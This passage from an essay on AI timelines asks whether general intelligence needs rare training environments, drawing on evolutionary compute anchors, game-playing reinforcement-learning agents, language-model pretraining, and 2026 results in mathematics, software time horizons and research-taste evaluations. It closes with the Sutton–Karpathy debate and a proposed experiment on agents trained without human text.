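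Cotra's evolutionary anchor also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines*, objected that neurons respond to a world, so a computer would have to simulate that world too. Shulman and Bostrom's figures leave out both the environment and the animals' bodies. A commenter on Sempere's essay calculated that 4 × 10^24 operations per second, less than half of what Cotra allowed for neurons, would provide about one high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of Earth's surface. That might be enough for large animals, but giving every nematode a modest graphics card would multiply Cotra's total by about ten million. The computation required therefore depends on how detailed the environment must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows.

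Both estimates are also based on a single history that we know produced intelligence. If only one rerun in a million would do so, repeating evolution blindly until it succeeded would take 10^47 operations on Cotra's figures instead of 10^41. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction for selection effects of up to a factor of a million. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate likewise applies only if intelligence was not hard to evolve. On the other hand, both estimates could be too high because neither allows for a model that starts with human language.

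### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's influential overall forecast put AGI at around the 2050s, and Ngo largely deferred to it in the 2022 interview. By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that date no longer plausible. The main error, which had little to do with animals, was underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, and most of the difference came from better algorithms. The essay also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, would barely have changed the forecast. (It gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, not Cotra's 10^41.)

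Growth this fast makes rarity less of an obstacle. The table shows the time between when someone could first afford one full course of training and when they could afford a blind search. The slower rate counts only growth in computation, and happens to match the rate Cotra assumed for total growth.

| Share of environments that work | Delay at 3.6-fold growth a year | Delay at 10.7-fold growth a year |
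|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| One in a thousand | 5.4 years | 2.9 years |
| One in a million | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |
| One in a trillion | 21.6 years | 11.7 years |

AGI-producing environments could therefore be quite rare without delaying AGI by more than a few years. The slower column is the safer estimate for environments that need elaborate simulation, because better training algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to run a simulated world. The last row is doubtful at either rate, since spending on computers cannot multiply every year for decades. If the share of suitable environments were close to Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case of one in 10^1000, no growth in computing would make a blind search possible.

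Forecasters now rely less on biology. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Cotra, Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that predictions about software engineering made that January already seemed much too conservative. The forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the length of tasks AI systems can complete, how much they speed up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. These measurements already reflect the environments engineers have found, so such a forecast needs a separate estimate of p only if further progress depends on finding a new kind of environment.

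## What have artificial training environments produced so far?

Engineers have trained some models from random settings using only the results of the models' own actions, usually in a game, and have started others by training them to predict human writing. The systems that started from text have turned out far more general, although no animal learned that way.

### Agents that started from nothing

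AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, became superhuman at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. Its successor MuZero also learned how each game works, but it too needed a separate network for each one. The StarCraft program AlphaStar began by imitating human players, and still needed a different agent for each of the game's three playable races.

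Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that DeepMind had never set out to build one agent for all these games. His defence is fair, and the narrow skills of these systems do not show what a more varied environment would produce.

OpenAI tried a richer setting in 2019. Teams of hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek in simulated rooms with boxes and ramps, and earned rewards only for hiding or finding. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then began locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. This tool use came from each team adapting to the other, since it earned no reward of its own. OpenAI then trained the agents further on five new tasks involving memory or moving objects. They did somewhat better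 than agents without hide-and-seek experience on three of the tasks, so what they had learned from competing was of limited use elsewhere.

DeepMind's XLand (2021) provided variety instead. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and goals, such as holding one object while keeping out of an opponent's sight. The final agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, spread over some 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. They then made progress on nearly all the new tasks DeepMind tried, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that were not in their training. When training had not given them a solution, they often moved objects around until they happened to reach the goal, and then stopped. This approach works in many games, but it is closer to persistent trial and error than to planning.

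In 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects turn into something new when they touch. Its tasks came from a generator that could produce more than 10^40 of them. The rules differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each one, which are the conditions that Stephens thought would favour learning in animals. The agent learned to learn, using its memory to work out new rules within a few attempts, without further training and about as quickly as human players. This is probably the closest that an agent trained without human data has come to the flexible intelligence of a crow. But all its tests came from the same generator as its training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and the same physics. It didn't acquire language or mathematics, which the tasks didn't require.

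More recent systems mix the two approaches. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that an agent can explore for a few minutes, and the company has tested its game-playing agent SIMA 2 in such scenes. Generated worlds could eventually be much more varied than XLand. However, Genie 3 learned from video, and SIMA 2 runs on a language model, so neither started from nothing. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has a model invent its own programming puzzles and checks the answers by running the code. It uses no human puzzles, but the model had already learned from human text.

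Sutton wants to train agents without human data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build ones that learn continuously from their own experience.

### Why the starting point matters

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the field's focus on games had been "a misstep". His own project at OpenAI was an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because an agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Companies now train such agents successfully, but they start from a language model.

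Suppose a task on a web page requires ten correct actions in a row, with 50 options each time. An agent that acts at random will succeed about once in 10^17 attempts. If it has learned enough from reading to choose correctly half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, which is frequent enough for training to reinforce the successful actions. Whether an environment offers an easy path to general intelligence therefore depends partly on what a model already knows when it starts training there.

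### Text as a training environment

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, so a confident mistake brings a much larger penalty than an uncertain one.

Predicting text involves many other tasks. A model predicts the end of a sum better if it can add, and the last line of a proof better if it can follow the argument. Predicting what a character in a story will say may require keeping track of what that character knows. These tasks come from text that people had already written for other reasons, so nobody had to design them.

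GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but it could translate, do simple arithmetic and pick up a new pattern from a few examples. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had expected AGI later than many colleagues did, largely because the hard paths hypothesis seemed plausible. GPT-3's generality persuaded Shah that a suitable environment might not be so hard to design, and that AGI might come sooner.

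Ngo also suggested that GPT-3 arguably could not reason, so its fluency might be another narrow skill, like playing chess. Ngo thought that models trained only to predict text might stop improving before they learned to reason. One critic replied that the training text was good enough and that the problem was GPT-3's architecture, the way its network is arranged.

Later models kept GPT-3's basic architecture and learned to reason, but companies had also changed the training environment by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. So Shah's optimism about designing environments has held up well. Ngo's doubt about text alone remains largely untested.

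A large model also has little room to store ready-made answers. The version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion adjustable numbers was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which Patel calculates leaves about 0.07 bits of storage for each token. The model cannot store most of its training text, so it has to learn patterns that summarise it. The human genome has even less room. At two bytes per number, this model takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the genome.

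Karpathy thinks models rely too much on stored knowledge, and that this is one reason they struggle with problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that learns and solves problems. Nobody has yet shown how cleanly the knowledge can be separated from the core.

### Mathematics and research in 2026

In Ngo's thought experiment about animals with extra neurons, the test of general intelligence was whether a species could do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. AI systems have now passed the mathematical part. In November 2026, a proof found with AI's help settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré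 claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the proof-checking program Lean has verified the main result.

The range of problems matters as much as their fame. In October, OpenAI posted manuscripts in which another of its models solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. One model worked on all of these problems, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for each board game.

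Progress in software has also been fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

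The discovery of scientific laws is harder to test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The test used eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with the same coding agent and limits.

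The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions by originality. Most adjusted or combined known methods, some changed a known method, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the problems may not have required invention, and the result is not clear evidence that models cannot invent. A clearer weakness was that models judged results less carefully than the experts did. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that,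 whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

These results show that models can investigate a problem that someone else has chosen and made measurable. Discovering a scientific law often requires finding the problem too, and TasteVal does not test that ability.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics and software. A few well-chosen environments may be enough for AGI if the resulting skills carry over to other work. Otherwise, designers will need a new environment for each kind of work.

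Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and that ordinary training makes a model solve the problems it has seen without making it generalise well. When a model does generalise, he thinks it is because researchers adjusted the system by hand until it did. Patel replied that coding agents increasingly choose program designs that engineers like, even though many other designs would also work.

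Experiments published in 2025 suggest that some transfer occurs. In *Absolute Zero*, practising on self-made programming puzzles raised models' average mathematics scores by about 11 to 15 percentage points. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most that improved at mathematics gained little elsewhere. The training method seemed to matter, because in a controlled comparison reinforcement learning on mathematics also helped with other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made a model worse at them.

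Reinforcement learning may also bring out abilities that a model already learned from text. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that, with enough attempts, models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it. The training mostly made correct answers more frequent. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer and found that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among existing abilities and longer training adds to them.

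Models remain much weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than chance.

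In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

Although the gap is growing, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on open-ended tasks that are hard to score. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four problems without telling the models how they would score the results. The efficiency of both models fell by about half or slightly more. But Claude Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when both knew the scoring method, and about nine times when neither did. If the newer model had only become better at pursuing a visible score, its lead should have shrunk. Four problems are too few to be sure, and the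 hidden scores still came from a program, whereas a new theory or research direction may have no agreed score at all.

### Squirrels, zebras and ghosts

Sutton and Karpathy both compare language models with animals but draw different conclusions. Sutton argues that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody shows a squirrel the correct action for each situation. In his view, language models learn what a person would say rather than how the world works. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is only "a small veneer on the surface". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, as AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that started from human games.

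Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, replies that Go is a simple, closed world, so AlphaZero's success there is weak evidence about learning in the real one. He also argues that animals inherit much of their ability from evolution. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour, which it could not do if it started by moving its muscles at random. Engineers cannot repeat evolution, so they use internet text to give a model a similar head start, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the resulting systems as ghosts, imperfect imitations of the people who wrote the text.

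A newborn zebra's ability to run is good evidence that animals inherit a great deal, but running is not general cognition. As Patel objected, evolution seems to provide mainly a way of learning, whereas text provides a lot of knowledge. Karpathy answered that training on text provides both, because a model also develops ways of learning from the material in its context window.

Sutton's claim about squirrels is hard to reconcile with the fact that only one clever lineage developed language and cumulative culture. Patel gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that nobody could work it out alone, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but considered such copying a small addition to ordinary learning. The ability to copy may well require only a small change to the brain, but that change could still be rare and have enormous consequences.

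Karpathy's *The space of minds* also explains why language models' abilities are so uneven. An animal must handle many tasks and hostile rivals, and failing at any of them can kill it. A language model does not die when it miscounts the letters in a word, so it is under less pressure to be good at everything. This explanation fits models that can prove famous conjectures but cannot design a useful test. The contrast with animals should not be exaggerated, though, because nutcrackers and *Heliconius* butterflies also have uneven abilities, and selection does not penalize an animal for failing at tasks that never arise in its habitat.

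### Common paths or a rare inheritance?

The success of language models has two possible explanations. Easy paths to general intelligence may be common, and text may be the first one engineers found. Or human text may be exceptional, because it records what the only lineage with cumulative culture has learned. A model trained on it would then benefit from a rare evolutionary history without repeating it.

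Several companies have built capable models with different data and methods, but all these models learned from much the same human writing. They share an inheritance, as crows and parrots do, so they should count as closer to one success than to many when we judge whether a wide range of environments can work.

The limited abilities of agents that started from nothing fit the inheritance explanation better. A lack of computation does not fully explain those limits. Training GPT-3 took only about three times as much computation as training AlphaStar, yet GPT-3 could do many more kinds of task. But StarCraft is a single game, and no developer is known to have spent as much computation on varied worlds like XLand as companies now spend on language models. Suppose the chance of seeing only limited agents so far was 70% if easy paths are common and 95% if text is exceptional. Someone who began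 with equal credence in the two explanations should then raise their credence in the inheritance explanation only slightly, to about 58%.

The new proofs are evidence against the strongest version of the inheritance explanation, in which models can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which human text gives models a starting point they could not have reached alone.

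One proposal for testing originality is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it can make that discovery. This would show whether the model can go beyond its sources but would not distinguish between the two explanations, because the older text is part of the same inheritance.

A better experiment would use no human text, video or demonstrations. Engineers would train agents in many different generated worlds, with as much computation as a leading language model receives. The agents would need varied problems, long lives, other agents to exchange signals with, and a way to leave records for later generations. The engineers would compare these agents with models that started from text by testing both on unfamiliar problems that can be explained without words. They would also watch for open-ended language and for knowledge that builds up over generations.

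If agents in even a few of these worlds reached human-level intelligence, human text could not be the only route to it. Failures would be harder to interpret, because the designers might have left out something important, used too little computation, or tried too few worlds. If three in ten worlds could produce AGI, the chance that 20 of them would all fail is less than 0.1%. If only one in ten could, that chance is about 12%, and it would take 44 worlds to bring it below 1%.
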